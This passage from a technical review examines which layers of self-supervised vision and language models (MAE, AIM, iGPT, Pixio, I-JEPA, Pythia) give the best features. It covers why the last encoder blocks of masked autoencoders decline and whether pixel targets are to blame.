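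Choosing a layer without seeing any labels is a harder test. Of three rules for doing this, the best on Pythia was to pick the layer with the lowest value of a measure called DiME, which scored 48.5, three points above the last layer. On LLM2Vec, the same rule scored 60.0 and picking the layer with the lowest dataset entropy scored 50.4, both below the last layer's 63.9. The third rule beat the last layer by only 0.4 points. The approach worked on Pythia, which is autoregressive, but largely failed on LLM2Vec, which reads in both directions. This gives some support to the claim that how a network reads and learns shapes its layers.

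### Seven image models, block by block

Skean and colleagues used seven vision models that share a design but differ in training. They include a ViT trained on labeled images; CLIP, trained on images with their captions; DINOv2, trained by self-distillation; and BEiT and an MAE, both trained to predict hidden patches. The other two are AIM, an autoregressive network that predicts an image patch by patch, and its successor AIMv2, which learns to predict text as well as patches.

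Skean and colleagues trained an attentive probe at every block of each frozen network, including a ViT-Large MAE. It is unclear which dataset they used, because it is given as ImageNet with all 1,000 classes in the main text and as the 100-class subset in the figure caption. A curve could peak at the same block on either dataset, but its height can't be compared with other work until this is resolved.

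Accuracy rose up to the last block in every model except AIM, where it peaked in the middle. AIM's prompt entropy also dipped at mid-depth, as Pythia's does. In most of the other models, dataset entropy climbed steadily with depth. Skean and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the kind of data, since a network that predicts patches in order resembles one that predicts words in order more than it resembles other image networks. Shrivastava and colleagues provide separate support from an MAE, in which they found that class separation grows with depth.

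Two of the seven models, AIMv2 and BEiT, complicate the entropy part of this argument because their entropy dips at mid-depth but their accuracy doesn't peak there. In BEiT, the dip in dataset entropy is large, yet accuracy rises through the last layer. Skean and colleagues suggest that learning to predict text alters how AIMv2 compresses its input, but they did not test this.

Low entropy isn't a general sign of quality either. Pythia's layers score higher where entropy is lower, and in a July 2025 talk on the work, Skean and colleagues offered this as a rule for autoregressive transformers. But in most of the image models, entropy and accuracy rise together. The paper's theory fits the image models' pattern, because it gives dataset entropy as an upper limit on how much the features can reveal about the input. It doesn't explain why Pythia does best where that limit is lowest.

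### Networks that read an image in order

Chen, Radford and colleagues had already reported the mid-depth peak in autoregressive image models in *Generative Pretraining From Pixels* (2020). They found it in iGPT, which uses the design of the language model GPT-2 almost unchanged. They shrank each image to 32, 48 or 64 pixels on a side, replaced every pixel with the nearest of 512 colours, and trained the network to predict each pixel from the ones above it and to its left. The version they studied most closely has 1.4 billion parameters and 48 blocks.

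Chen and colleagues trained a linear probe on the averaged tokens of each block, using three small labelled datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10. Accuracy rose until about the middle of the network and then fell. On CIFAR-10 the best block reached 96.3%, and the last block was 2.4 points lower, which they point out was the difference between a baseline and a record at the time. By contrast, the features of networks trained on labels, such as Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, tend to improve up to the last layer.

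Chen and colleagues suggest that iGPT works in two phases. In the first, each position gathers information from its surroundings and builds a representation of the whole image. In the second, the network uses that representation to predict the next pixel. They compare the two phases to an encoder and a decoder, which the network has learned to fit inside one uniform stack of layers.

The late blocks still have some use, however. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned iGPT, training went faster with the classifier attached to the best block, but attaching it at the end eventually gave higher accuracy.

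AIM is a larger and more modern version of the same idea. El-Nouby, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Pre-training of Large Autoregressive Image Models*, cut each image into $K$ patches, put them in reading order, and factorised the probability of the image as

$$P(x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P(x_k \mid x_{<k})$$

where $x_{<k}$ stands for all the patches before patch $k$. With a Gaussian of fixed width for each factor, maximising this probability amounts to minimising the squared error on the next patch. The target is the normalised pixels of He and colleagues' MAE, which gave better features than raw pixels or discrete codes.

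Autoregressive training lets each token attend only to earlier positions, so that it has no access to the patch it must predict. Later users want every patch to attend to every other, but when a network trained this way was switched to unrestricted attention, its linear-probe accuracy dropped from 69.5% to 30.9%. El-Nouby and colleagues therefore let an initial run of patches, of random length, attend to one another during training, and scored only the predictions after it. The network trained this way reached 70.0% with unrestricted attention.

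They trained four sizes on about two billion web images plus ImageNet, then froze them and trained attentive probes on ImageNet labels.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Blocks | Last layer (%) | Best layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM-0.6B | 0.6 | 24 | 78.5 | 79.4 |
| AIM-1B | 1.2 | 24 | 80.6 | 82.3 |
| AIM-3B | 2.7 | 24 | 82.2 | 83.3 |
| AIM-7B | 6.5 | 32 | 82.4 | 84.0 |

The best layer is about two-thirds of the way up in all four networks, which for AIM-7B is block 20. It is only modestly better than the last layer, and El-Nouby and colleagues stress that accuracy doesn't drop steeply after the peak. Their standard probe averages the features of the last six blocks, so the "last layer" figures are probably averages too. In a single network, the best layer will often beat the last by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain why the peak falls at a similar depth in all four.

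Block 20 also outperforms the last layer beyond ImageNet. El-Nouby and colleagues tested AIM-7B on 15 recognition datasets, and the earlier block did better on 12 of them, with an average of 79.6% against 77.8%. The largest gain, 8.1 points, was on infographics. The last layer did better on satellite photographs and two kinds of microscope image, but its lead exceeded a point only on pictures of cells.

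El-Nouby and colleagues attribute the early peak to the mismatch between generating an image and classifying it, so the most meaningful features need not be near the output. Fine-tuning AIM-7B with LoRA, which makes small additions to a network's weights, raised its accuracy from 82.4% to 86.3%, more than twice the gain from choosing a better layer.

### Does the objective explain the difference?

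Chen and colleagues' account of iGPT gives a good reason to expect an MAE's features to improve up to the last encoder layer. On this account, a network that predicts pixels first builds a representation of the image and then uses it to generate the pixels. iGPT does both in the same stack of layers, and its best features lie where the first phase ends. An MAE leaves the generation to a separate decoder, so its last encoder block doesn't need to hold the colours of a missing patch.

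This is a reason to credit the separate decoder, but masked training doesn't always use one. BEiT has only a linear layer after its encoder, so on the two-phase account its features should peak in the middle layers, like iGPT's. Skean and colleagues found that they don't, which favours the masked objective over the decoder as the explanation. However, Bao and colleagues reported the linear-probe score of BEiT's best intermediate layer, which they would have had little reason to do if the last layer were always best. Skean and colleagues used an attentive probe, which can recover information that a linear probe on averaged tokens misses, so it could flatten a decline that a linear probe would show.

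AIM complicates the comparison. It also has a head, 12 feedforward blocks that El-Nouby and colleagues discard after training, yet it still peaks early. This head processes each patch separately, so patches can exchange information only in the main network, whereas an MAE's decoder uses attention to carry information to the hidden positions. When El-Nouby and colleagues replaced the head with a full transformer, linear-probe accuracy rose only from 70.0% to 70.5%. They ran that test at a single depth, so it doesn't show whether the peak would have moved.

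If the training objective determines how feature quality changes from layer to layer, the same network should have its best layer at a different depth when trained with masking than when trained autoregressively. Two groups came close to testing this. Chen and colleagues trained iGPT's network to fill in a random 15% of the pixels instead of predicting them in order. On CIFAR-10 this version was worse at every layer, by more than a point at its best layer, and on ImageNet its best layer was 6 points behind. Fine-tuning closed most of the gap on CIFAR-10 (98.6% against 99.0%) and reversed it on ImageNet (66.5% against 66.3%). El-Nouby and colleagues trained AIM-0.6B's network with masking and got 77.8% accuracy with 75% of patches hidden and 70.3% with half hidden, against 78.2% for the autoregressive version. Both groups compared how good the features were, but not which layer was best, so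 neither tested the claim directly.

Without it, the evidence is a correlation across very few networks. Skean and colleagues' set includes two models with an autoregressive objective, one of which peaks in the middle, and two with a purely masked objective, both of which improve up to the last layer. AIM also differs from the MAE in its training images, head and size. The figure's caption describes all seven models as the same 24-layer ViT-Large, but the three AIM models with 24 blocks have tokens of length 1,536 or more, against 1,024 for a ViT-Large. Any of these differences could move a peak by a few blocks. El-Nouby and colleagues measured the whole effect at 0.9 points for the smallest of the three.

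The comparison between text and images has a similar weakness. Most of the 32 language tasks compare embeddings by distance or similarity, without a trained classifier. On images, Skean and colleagues trained a probe with learned pooling at every block. This difference in testing may partly explain why BERT's middle layers score best on text while the MAE's last block scores best on images.

The tests also differ in how close they are to the training data. The MAE learned from ImageNet images, and Skean and colleagues tested it on ImageNet. BERT's embedding tasks did not match its training data as closely. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2026) describes a probe that learns which layers of a vision transformer to use. Across 20 datasets, the tasks least like the pretraining data gained most from the intermediate layers. In *Layer by layer, module by module*, Odonnat and colleagues attribute weak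 late layers mainly to the shift between pretraining and test data. A rising curve on ImageNet therefore can't show whether an MAE's last block is still the best one for satellite photographs or medical scans.

In He and colleagues' experiments, a deeper decoder made the encoder's last block much more useful to a linear probe, even though the task was unchanged. The objective alone therefore doesn't determine how useful that block is. Other groups have measured a peak in usefulness before the last block in MAEs as well.

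## The view that the last encoder blocks take over the decoder's work

Benedikt Alkin and colleagues ran the k-NN test on every block of the encoders that He and colleagues released. Accuracy rose through most of the network and then fell over the last blocks, by more in the larger encoders. In *MIM-Refiner*, they argue that the decoder is too small to keep lowering the loss by itself, so training turns the last encoder blocks into extra decoder blocks, whose features suit reconstructing pixels better than recognition. He and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for the poor linear-probe score they got with a one-block decoder. Skean and colleagues found no such fall in a ViT-Large MAE, though they used an attentive probe rather than k-NN.

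### A decoder that stays the same size

He and colleagues gave every encoder the same decoder, which has 8 blocks of width 512 and about 26 million parameters. The encoder's share of the parameters therefore grows with its size, from 76.7% for ViT-Base to 92.1% for ViT-Large and 96.0% for ViT-Huge.

Alkin and colleagues reason that beyond some encoder size, the decoder can't lower the loss any further by itself. The loss can then fall only if the encoder does part of the pixel reconstruction, and its last blocks feed the decoder. Because the loss measures only pixel error, nothing in it preserves features useful for recognition.

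To find out which blocks do this work, they froze the encoder, attached a new two-block decoder after each block and trained only these decoders, for 20 epochs. The loss $L(b)$ of the decoder after block $b$ shows how easily a small decoder can turn that block's features into pixels. They already had the k-NN accuracy $A(b)$ of every block. They then took the change from each block to the next and divided it by the largest such change in the network:

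$$g_A(b) = \frac{A(b)-A(b-1)}{\max_{c}\,[A(c)-A(c-1)]}, \qquad g_L(b) = \frac{L(b-1)-L(b)}{\max_{c}\,[L(c-1)-L(c)]}$$

Both quantities have a maximum of 1. A positive value means the block improved the score, and a negative value means the block worsened it.

In a ViT-Huge, the early blocks improve both k-NN accuracy and reconstruction loss. The middle blocks raise k-NN accuracy a great deal but barely lower the loss, which Alkin and colleagues take as a sign that these blocks form abstractions. In the late blocks, the loss improves faster again while k-NN accuracy falls. A ViT-Large behaves similarly.

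Part of this pattern is unsurprising. A new decoder should do best on the last block's output in any MAE, because training adjusted only that block's output to suit a decoder. The fall in k-NN accuracy over the same blocks is more informative. The two-block decoders are also weaker than the original eight-block one. They do better with features that are already close to pixels, so they may exaggerate how much of the pixel reconstruction the late blocks did during pretraining. Because the formula scales each score by its own maximum, the curves show where the gains occur but not how many points accuracy drops for a given improvement in loss.

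Another weakness of the k-NN test is that Alkin and colleagues ran it on the class token. The MAE loss isn't computed on that token, so a fall in accuracy might only mean that the class token gets worse. But they also trained a segmentation probe on the patch tokens of each block, and its performance declined towards the last blocks too.

Alkin and colleagues also found the decline outside MAEs, in the larger versions of data2vec 2.0, which predicts another network's features instead of pixels, and in three other masked image models. They found similar trends in masked models of video and audio, and in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, often in smaller models than for images. RoBERTa is a useful case because it has no separate transformer decoder, so if late blocks do decode, they must do so in RoBERTa.

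### Where the peaks lie

Alkin and colleagues plotted their curves without listing the values. *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tabulates scores for every fourth block of the released ViT-Huge MAE and every third block of the released ViT-Large MAE.

| Encoder | Block | k-NN, ImageNet (%) | Segmentation, ADE20K (mIoU) | Depth, NYUv2 (RMSE, lower is better) |
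|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | 16 of 32 | 51.1 | 37.3 | 0.612 |
| | 20 | 61.9 | 38.4 | 0.564 |
| | 24 | 62.1 | 37.4 | 0.574 |
| | 28 | 60.1 | 36.3 | 0.583 |
| | 32 | 55.0 | 35.1 | 0.593 |
| ViT-L/16 | 12 of 24 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.711 |
| | 15 | 40.7 | 34.3 | 0.622 |
| | 18 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 0.582 |
| | 21 | 61.1 | 35.4 | 0.585 |
| | 24 | 57.7 | 34.2 | 0.585 |

In the ViT-Huge, segmentation and depth results are best at block 20. k-NN accuracy peaks at block 24 but is only 0.2 points lower at block 20. In the ViT-Large, segmentation and depth results are best at block 18 and k-NN accuracy at block 21. Not every block was tested, so the true peaks could be a block or two to either side. From its best block to its last, the ViT-Large loses 3.4 points of k-NN accuracy and the ViT-Huge loses 7.1, including 5.1 between blocks 28 and 32.

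The evidence for other sizes is thinner. For the ViT-Base there is only the plotted curve in *MIM-Refiner*, where the fall is smaller than in the bigger models. There is also an MAE with about 2 billion parameters in 24 blocks, for which Alkin and colleagues give only the last block's k-NN accuracy, 67.1%. On the same test the ViT-Huge scores 58.1%, so a larger encoder does not always have a worse final block. Without scores for its other blocks, we can't tell where the 2-billion-parameter model peaks. (The ViT-Huge's 58.1% here and 55.0% in the table come from different settings. Alkin and colleagues tuned the number of neighbours for MAEs, while Yang and colleagues always used ten.)

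### Retraining the late blocks

Alkin and colleagues propose to repair a finished MAE by retraining it briefly with a contrastive loss. They discard the decoder and attach a small network, called a head, to the class token after each block in roughly the last third of the encoder. That means 8 heads for a ViT-Large and 12 for a ViT-Huge. Each head turns the class token of image $i$ into a vector $z_i$ of length 1, and its loss for that image is

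$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(n_i \cdot z_i/\tau)}{\exp(n_i \cdot z_i/\tau) + \sum_{j \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sg}(z_j)\cdot z_i/\tau)}, \qquad n_i = \arg\max_{q \in Q}\; q \cdot z_i$$

$Q$ is a queue of about 65,000 vectors from earlier batches, and $n_i$ is the one closest to $z_i$, which often comes from a picture of the same kind of thing. The loss falls as $z_i$ moves towards $n_i$ and rises as $z_i$ moves towards the vectors $z_j$ of the other images in the batch. The temperature $\tau$, 0.3 for a ViT-Huge, sets how strongly the closest vectors dominate the sum. The symbol sg, for "stop gradient", means that this term doesn't adjust the $z_j$. The printed formula uses the neighbour of $z_i$ itself, although elsewhere the paper describes pulling $z_i$ towards the neighbour of another view of the same image, which is the more usual method.

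The queue holds vectors from slightly older versions of the network, so Alkin and colleagues use it only to find $n_i$. When they also replaced the other images' vectors with neighbours from the queue, training a ViT-Huge became unstable and its k-NN accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 80.7%.

Retraining a ViT-Large or ViT-Huge MAE takes 30 epochs, compared with 1,600 for He and colleagues' pretraining. The learning rate is multiplied by 0.65 for each block down from the top, so a block twelve places below the top has about 0.6% of the top block's learning rate, and the early blocks hardly change.

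| ImageNet test of the ViT-H/14 MAE | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN, last block | 58.1 | 82.3 |
| Linear probe | 78.2 | 83.7 |
| One label per class | 7.2 | 59.5 |
| Two labels per class | 14.1 | 68.5 |
| Five labels per class | 40.2 | 73.8 |
| 1% of labels (about 13 per class) | 72.8 | 77.4 |
| 10% of labels | 81.2 | 82.1 |
| All labels, full fine-tuning | 86.7 | 86.9 |

In the tests with one, two and five labels per class, Alkin and colleagues fine-tuned the original MAE, because masked models do better with fine-tuning. For the retrained MAE, they fitted a linear classifier to the frozen class token. The linear probe can use the last four blocks together as input.

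The benefit shrinks as labels become plentiful, from 52 points with one label per class to 0.2 points with all of them. Since the same network reaches only 83.1% without pretraining, the encoder must have learned what it needed for recognition during pretraining, and training on 1.3 million labels is enough to make that information usable by changing the late blocks. So the decline affects how the last blocks represent the information much more than what the network has learned. It matters when using frozen features or few labels, but hardly at all with a large labelled dataset.

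The retrained encoders did worse on a few tasks in the appendix, although Alkin and colleagues write that they found no setting where refinement would be undesirable. Object detection on COCO, a standard benchmark, fell from 55.2 to 54.9 for the ViT-Large MAE, and slightly for two other masked models. After fine-tuning on 1,000 labelled images to judge the horizontal angle from which a toy was photographed, the original ViT-Large MAE scored 46.1% and the retrained one 39.0%. For the vertical angle, the score fell from 51.9% to 46.5%. Contrastive training plausibly loses information about viewpoint because it pulls the representations of different views together.

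The gains from contrastive training support this view less than the table suggests. In a ViT-Huge pretrained with data2vec 2.0, a single contrastive head on the last block raised k-NN accuracy from 48.0% to 80.7%, and heads on all of the last twelve blocks raised it to 82.3%. Including the earlier blocks, where the features were best, therefore added only 1.6 points. The ViT-Base MAE, where the decline is smallest, gained 25.5 points, slightly more than the ViT-Huge MAE's 24.2, so contrastive training seems to help k-NN whether or not the late blocks had been decoding. The gain from the extra heads does fit the view, though, since the 1.6 points in the ViT-Huge were twice the 0.8 points in the ViT-Large, where the decline is smaller.

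A less prominent experiment is more informative about what the late blocks contribute. Alkin and colleagues replaced every block after the best one with a copy of the best block. They set the copies' output weights to zero, so that features initially passed through the residual connections unchanged, and then retrained with a single head on the last block. The MAEs' k-NN accuracy was 81.5% with a ViT-Large, the same as with the full method, and 81.8% with a ViT-Huge, half a point lower than with the full method. So what the original late blocks had learned was almost useless for telling classes apart, or at least quick to relearn. However, deleting the last few blocks or restarting them from random weights had little success.

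### Changing the pretraining instead

Yang and colleagues, at Meta and the University of Hong Kong, agree that the decoder is too weak, but they change the pretraining rather than the finished encoder. Their model, Pixio, is an MAE that still predicts pixels. It has a deeper decoder and more class tokens, masks larger pieces of each image, and was trained on 2 billion images.

To study each change they trained ViT-Huge encoders with 16-pixel patches on ImageNet-21K, a larger relative of ImageNet with 13 million images, until each network had seen about 5 billion images. With the standard decoder, 8 blocks of width 512, k-NN accuracy on ImageNet was 35.3%. With 32 blocks of the same width it was 55.8%. Segmentation on ADE20K rose from 35.8 to 40.4 mIoU, and the error in depth estimation on NYUv2 fell from 0.431 to 0.410. The full grid of k-NN accuracies shows that depth is not the whole story:

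| Decoder width | 8 blocks | 16 blocks | 32 blocks | 48 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 32.6 | 38.6 | 47.2 | 43.7 |
| 384 | 35.2 | 48.6 | 56.2 | 55.6 |
| 512 | 35.3 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 57.6 |
| 768 | 44.2 | 58.3 | 49.0 | 32.0 |

At the standard width, going from 8 decoder blocks to 16 gives almost all of the improvement. At width 768, accuracy peaks at 16 blocks and then falls sharply, until the largest decoder does worse than the standard one. Yang and colleagues suggest that a decoder with too much capacity does the encoder's job, or memorises visual detail, and leaves the encoder with little to learn. They did not measure this, and accuracy could also fall because a very large decoder is hard to train.

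In He and colleagues' 2021 table, a decoder with 12 blocks did no better than one with 8. That seems to conflict with the results above, but the 2021 experiment used a smaller encoder (ViT-Large), far fewer images and a linear probe, and the argument for a deeper decoder is that larger encoders need one.

**Larger masks.** Yang and colleagues hide larger pieces so that the network can't copy a patch from its neighbours. When an MAE hides 75% of patches at random, the chance that all four patches bordering a hidden one are also hidden is $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$, so roughly 68% of hidden patches touch a visible one. If it hides 2 × 2 blocks instead, each hidden patch has only two neighbours outside its own block, and the share falls to $1 - 0.75^2 \approx 44\%$. With 4 × 4 blocks it is about 23%.

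With the standard decoder, hiding 2 × 2 blocks of patches raised k-NN accuracy from 35.3% to 54.3%. Segmentation improved by 6 points and the depth error fell from 0.431 to 0.362, both larger improvements than the 32-block decoder gave. Blocks of 4 × 4 patches gave 43.3% by k-NN but the best segmentation, and blocks of 8 × 8 did badly, presumably because nothing nearby was left to predict from. He and colleagues had found that masking in blocks made results worse, but their blocks were much larger.

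Yang and colleagues also added class tokens, each free to collect different information about the image, and averaged them for the k-NN test. With a 32-block decoder and 2 × 2 masks, going from one token to four raised k-NN accuracy from 63.3% to 75.1%, while more than four brought no further gain. Segmentation rose only from 44.5 to 44.8 mIoU and the depth error didn't improve, so the patch features had barely changed. This is a reason for caution about the k-NN curves, which supply much of the evidence for the decline, because they depend heavily on how well a token with no loss applied to it happens to summarise the image.

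The 2 billion training images come from the web, where product photographs and pictures full of text are common. Yang and colleagues first trained a Pixio model on the raw collection and measured its reconstruction loss on every image. They then kept each image with a probability equal to its loss, which removed many of the images that are easy to rebuild. Documents full of text are hard to rebuild, so this step tends to keep them, and a separate filter removed images with little variety of colour. Filtering raised k-NN accuracy from 54.2% to 59.5% and segmentation from 44.7 to 46.8 mIoU.

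With the same design and number of training steps, training on the web images instead of the original ImageNet lowered k-NN accuracy on ImageNet from 77.2% to 59.5%. It improved depth estimation (0.321 against 0.395, where lower is better) and segmentation (46.8 against 42.9 mIoU). The web images didn't make up for the lack of the other changes, though. The original MAE design, trained on the same 2 billion filtered images, reached only 37.9% by k-NN and 37.2 mIoU in segmentation.

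### Pixio compared with DINOv3

The largest Pixio has a 48-block, 5.4-billion-parameter encoder, a 32-block decoder and 8 class tokens. Yang and colleagues trained it with masks of 4 × 4 patches, then trained smaller encoders to reproduce its features. They compare one of these, a ViT-Huge with 631 million parameters, with one of the smaller DINOv3 encoders, which has 841 million.

| Test | DINOv3, ViT-H+ | Pixio, ViT-H |
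|---|---|---|
| Depth, NYUv2, linear head (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.559 | 0.366 |
| Depth, NYUv2, DPT head (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.320 | 0.268 |
| Depth, KITTI, DPT head (RMSE, lower is better) | 2.386 | 2.210 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K, linear head (mIoU) | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K, DPT head (mIoU) | 52.3 | 53.6 |
| Segmentation, LoveDA satellite images, DPT head (mIoU) | 55.3 | 54.7 |
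| Robot control, average of four benchmarks | 75.3 | 78.4 |

The encoders are frozen in the depth and segmentation tests. KITTI is a set of driving scenes. A DPT head is a larger trainable network that takes features from four stages of the encoder, so scores with it don't depend on the last block alone.

Pixio is clearly better than DINOv3 on depth and does about as well on segmentation. It also does better when Yang and colleagues use it inside MapAnything, a system that reconstructs a three-dimensional scene from two photographs. On indoor scenes, the score for recovering the camera's position was 80.5 with Pixio and 68.5 with DINOv3. This is surprising because Pixio trained on single images, while DINOv3 trains on several views of each image.

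Pixio trails DINOv3 in a few places. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both encoders to judge relative depth and tested them on unfamiliar datasets, DINOv3 was better on KITTI and, by one of two measures, much better on the animated film Sintel (an error of 0.393 against 0.535). They attribute the KITTI result to the many street scenes in the DINO models' training data. Pixio is also behind on ImageNet in a linear probe, although the gap narrows a lot once the last encoder block is trainable. About a tenth of DINOv3's training data consists of repeated ImageNet images, which Pixio's training set deliberately excludes. The comparison of training sets above suggests that this difference matters a great deal on ImageNet. Even so, the pattern is familiar for an MAE, in that the encoder contains the information but not where a linear probe can use it.

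### Does the decoder cause the decline?

If a weak decoder causes the decline, Pixio's encoder should improve all the way to its last block. It nearly does on the tests that use patches. Segmentation is 50.7 mIoU at the best block and 50.2 at the last, and the depth error is only 0.006 higher at the last block. Yang and colleagues conclude that the deeper decoder has largely solved the problem. Their k-NN scores are less clear-cut, rising from 70.2% at block 24 to 70.8% at block 30 and then falling steadily to 68.4% at block 48. This 2.4-point fall is a third of the one in the ViT-Huge MAE. But the peak comes 62% of the way up the network, compared with 75% in the MAE, so the best layer for k-NN hasn't moved towards the end.

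The parameter counts don't fit this view well either. Pixio's decoder has 103 million parameters, less than 2% of the network, compared with 4% for the decoder of the ViT-Huge MAE, yet the decline is smaller in Pixio. If decoder capacity matters, the relevant measure must be something like the number of successive steps the decoder can take, not its share of the parameters.

In *Rethinking Patch Dependence for Masked Autoencoders*, Fu, Lian and colleagues (2024) introduced CrossMAE, another MAE with a deeper decoder, designed to take less computation to train. They had noticed that the mask tokens in an MAE's decoder attend much more to the visible patches than to one another, so they removed attention among the mask tokens. Each mask token in CrossMAE gathers information only from the encoder's features, over 12 decoder blocks, which lets the decoder predict some of the hidden patches without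 processing the others.

CrossMAE also gives its decoder access to more of the encoder. In place of the last block's output, decoder block $k$ receives a weighted mixture of the outputs $f_j$ of several encoder blocks, with weights learned in training:

$$t_k = \sum_j w^k_j f_j$$

The later decoder blocks, which add most of the fine detail, learned to draw on the early encoder blocks, while the earlier decoder blocks drew on the late encoder blocks.

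CrossMAE should be close to ideal for keeping the decoder's work out of the last encoder blocks, because its decoder has more steps and can fetch low-level detail directly from the early blocks. Yet when Alkin and colleagues ran their k-NN test on CrossMAE, the accuracy of the ViT-Large version still declined over its last blocks. Fu and colleagues could not have seen this decline in their own tests, which measure accuracy after fine-tuning. In those tests, CrossMAE equals or slightly beats the MAE at every size, with 86.4% against 85.8% for a ViT-Huge.

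CrossMAE may not be evidence against this view, because its 12 decoder blocks are simpler than an MAE's and may be no better at producing pixels than 8 ordinary ones.

An experiment by Yang and colleagues is harder to dismiss. Like Fu and colleagues, they thought the last block was doing too much, so they fed features from four encoder stages into an ordinary decoder. The improvements were marginal and inconsistent across tasks, and they dropped the idea.

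The masking results are the biggest difficulty for this view. Hiding 2 × 2 blocks raised k-NN accuracy by 19 points with the decoder unchanged, and the 32-block decoder raised it by 20.5 points with the masks unchanged. If the two changes worked independently, using both would give about 75% accuracy. Yang and colleagues measured 63.3%, so the effects overlap heavily and the changes probably act on the same weakness. On the decoder view, that weakness could be how much of the fine pixel work the encoder has to do. A deeper decoder takes on more of that work, and larger masks remove some of it, because the network can't predict fine detail far from any visible patch and stops producing it. This account is reasonable, but it makes decoder size only one of several causes. Both changes may instead improve the whole encoder, in which case the late blocks are not special.

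An experiment could separate these two possibilities by training the same encoder with the same images, masks and class tokens, and varying only the number of decoder blocks, say 4, 8, 16 and 32. It would then test every encoder block with k-NN and a probe on the patch tokens, and also attach Alkin and colleagues' small decoders to each block. If a deeper decoder does work that the late blocks would otherwise do, the late blocks' scores should rise while the score at the old peak stays about the same, and the best block should move towards the end. The late blocks should also contribute less to lowering the reconstruction loss. If a deeper decoder just trains a better encoder, scores should rise at every block, and the curve of scores across blocks should keep its shape. Repeating the experiment with 2 × 2 masks and the standard decoder would show whether larger masks work in the same way.

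Yang and colleagues have already trained most of the networks needed to test this view, since they paired one encoder design with sixteen decoders. But they don't break down those encoders' scores by block. The networks they did test block by block, the two released MAEs and the 5.4-billion-parameter Pixio, differ in encoder size, training images, masks and class tokens as well as in decoder.

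## The view that pixels are the wrong thing to predict

Deeper decoders and larger masks both reduce how much fine pixel detail an MAE's encoder has to handle. Other researchers would drop the pixel target and have the network predict features of the hidden region instead. They argue that the easiest way to lower pixel error is to accurately predict the parts of an image that matter least for recognising it. If they are right, the pixel target causes MAEs' weak linear-probe scores, and a better decoder or mask can only reduce the problem.

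### What pixel error rewards

The simplest autoencoder has no masking, uses one matrix each for its encoder and decoder, and keeps only $k$ numbers per image. It can do no better than principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in pixel space along which images vary most and stores each image's position along the first $k$ of them. Leaving out a direction adds the variance along it to the squared error, so a direction's importance to the loss depends only on its variance, whatever it represents.

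Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, tested whether the directions that explain the most pixel variance are also the most useful for recognition. They computed these directions for TinyImagenet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, kept only some of them in every image, and trained a small convolutional classifier on the result. The classifier reached 45% accuracy with the top directions, which explain 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with the bottom directions, which explain only 20%. (The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap.) The comparison is uneven, because a few directions hold most of the variance in photographs and the bottom set therefore keeps far more numbers per image. Still, it is striking that the classifier did better with the directions that matter least to pixel error.

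The mismatch between reconstruction and classification depends on the images. Balestriero and LeCun scored how well a linear classifier can fit the labels from the $k$ directions that reconstruct best. For pictures without a background, the score is high when $k$ is just a fifth of the input's dimensions. The score is lower for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, than for CIFAR-10, which has 10. On TinyImagenet it rises only in proportion to $k$, so the two tasks are fully aligned only if the network keeps every direction.

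They also found that several unmasked autoencoders learned the high-variance directions first and the low-variance ones much later, and they offer this as the reason an MAE's probe score is still rising after 1,600 epochs. Their proof that the linear analysis carries over to deep encoders holds at the start of training, or throughout if the decoder is linear. An MAE's decoder is an eight-block transformer, so for MAEs the proof covers only the start.

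In another experiment, they trained pairs of convolutional autoencoders on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. One network in each pair only reconstructed images, and the other also had to classify them from the same code. For the same reconstruction error, accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Pixel error is therefore a poor guide to feature quality, but good features don't require higher pixel error, and a network needs only some additional training signal to learn them.

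On the newer account, pixel error gives too little weight to the low-variance part of the image. Experiments by He and colleagues with other targets fit this account, since both of their scores fell when the target lacked fine detail and rose when normalised patches gave it more weight. Bao and colleagues had instead worried that pixel prediction puts too much emphasis on fine detail.

Masking is one possible push, and Balestriero and LeCun show that not every corruption of the input will do. Suppose a linear autoencoder has to remove Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ from its input. It then ranks a direction of variance $\lambda$ by

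$$\frac{\lambda^2}{\lambda+\sigma^2}$$

which always grows with $\lambda$. The order of the directions stays the same, so the network keeps the ones that PCA would keep, however strong the noise. In this linear setting, they prove, Gaussian noise can't help any later task. Masking does change the order. In their calculations it helped on CIFAR-100, mostly when $k$ was small, and hurt on handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification already agreed, unless the masked squares were single pixels.

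### Predicting features instead

The main alternative to predicting pixels is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun proposed in 2022. Assran, Duval and colleagues introduced the image version, I-JEPA, in *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023). It uses two encoders of the same design and a small predictor.

For each image, the program picks four target blocks, each covering 15–20% of the picture, and one large context block covering 85–100%. It then removes from the context every patch that overlaps a target. The context encoder processes what is left, about 68 of the 196 patches on average. The target encoder processes the whole image, and the program reads off its output tokens at the target positions. The predictor, a narrow transformer with 6 blocks for a ViT-Base, receives the context tokens and a mask token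 with a position embedding for each target patch, and outputs a predicted vector for each. With $\hat{s}_t$ for the prediction at position $t$, $f_\xi(x)_t$ for the target encoder's token there, and $T$ for the set of target positions, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\big\lVert \hat{s}_t - \mathrm{sg}\big(f_\xi(x)_t\big)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The stop-gradient sg means that training adjusts the context encoder and the predictor but not the target encoder. After each step, the target encoder's weights $\xi$ move slightly towards the context encoder's weights $\theta$:

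$$\xi \leftarrow \tau\xi + (1-\tau)\theta$$

with $\tau$ rising from 0.996 to 1 over training.

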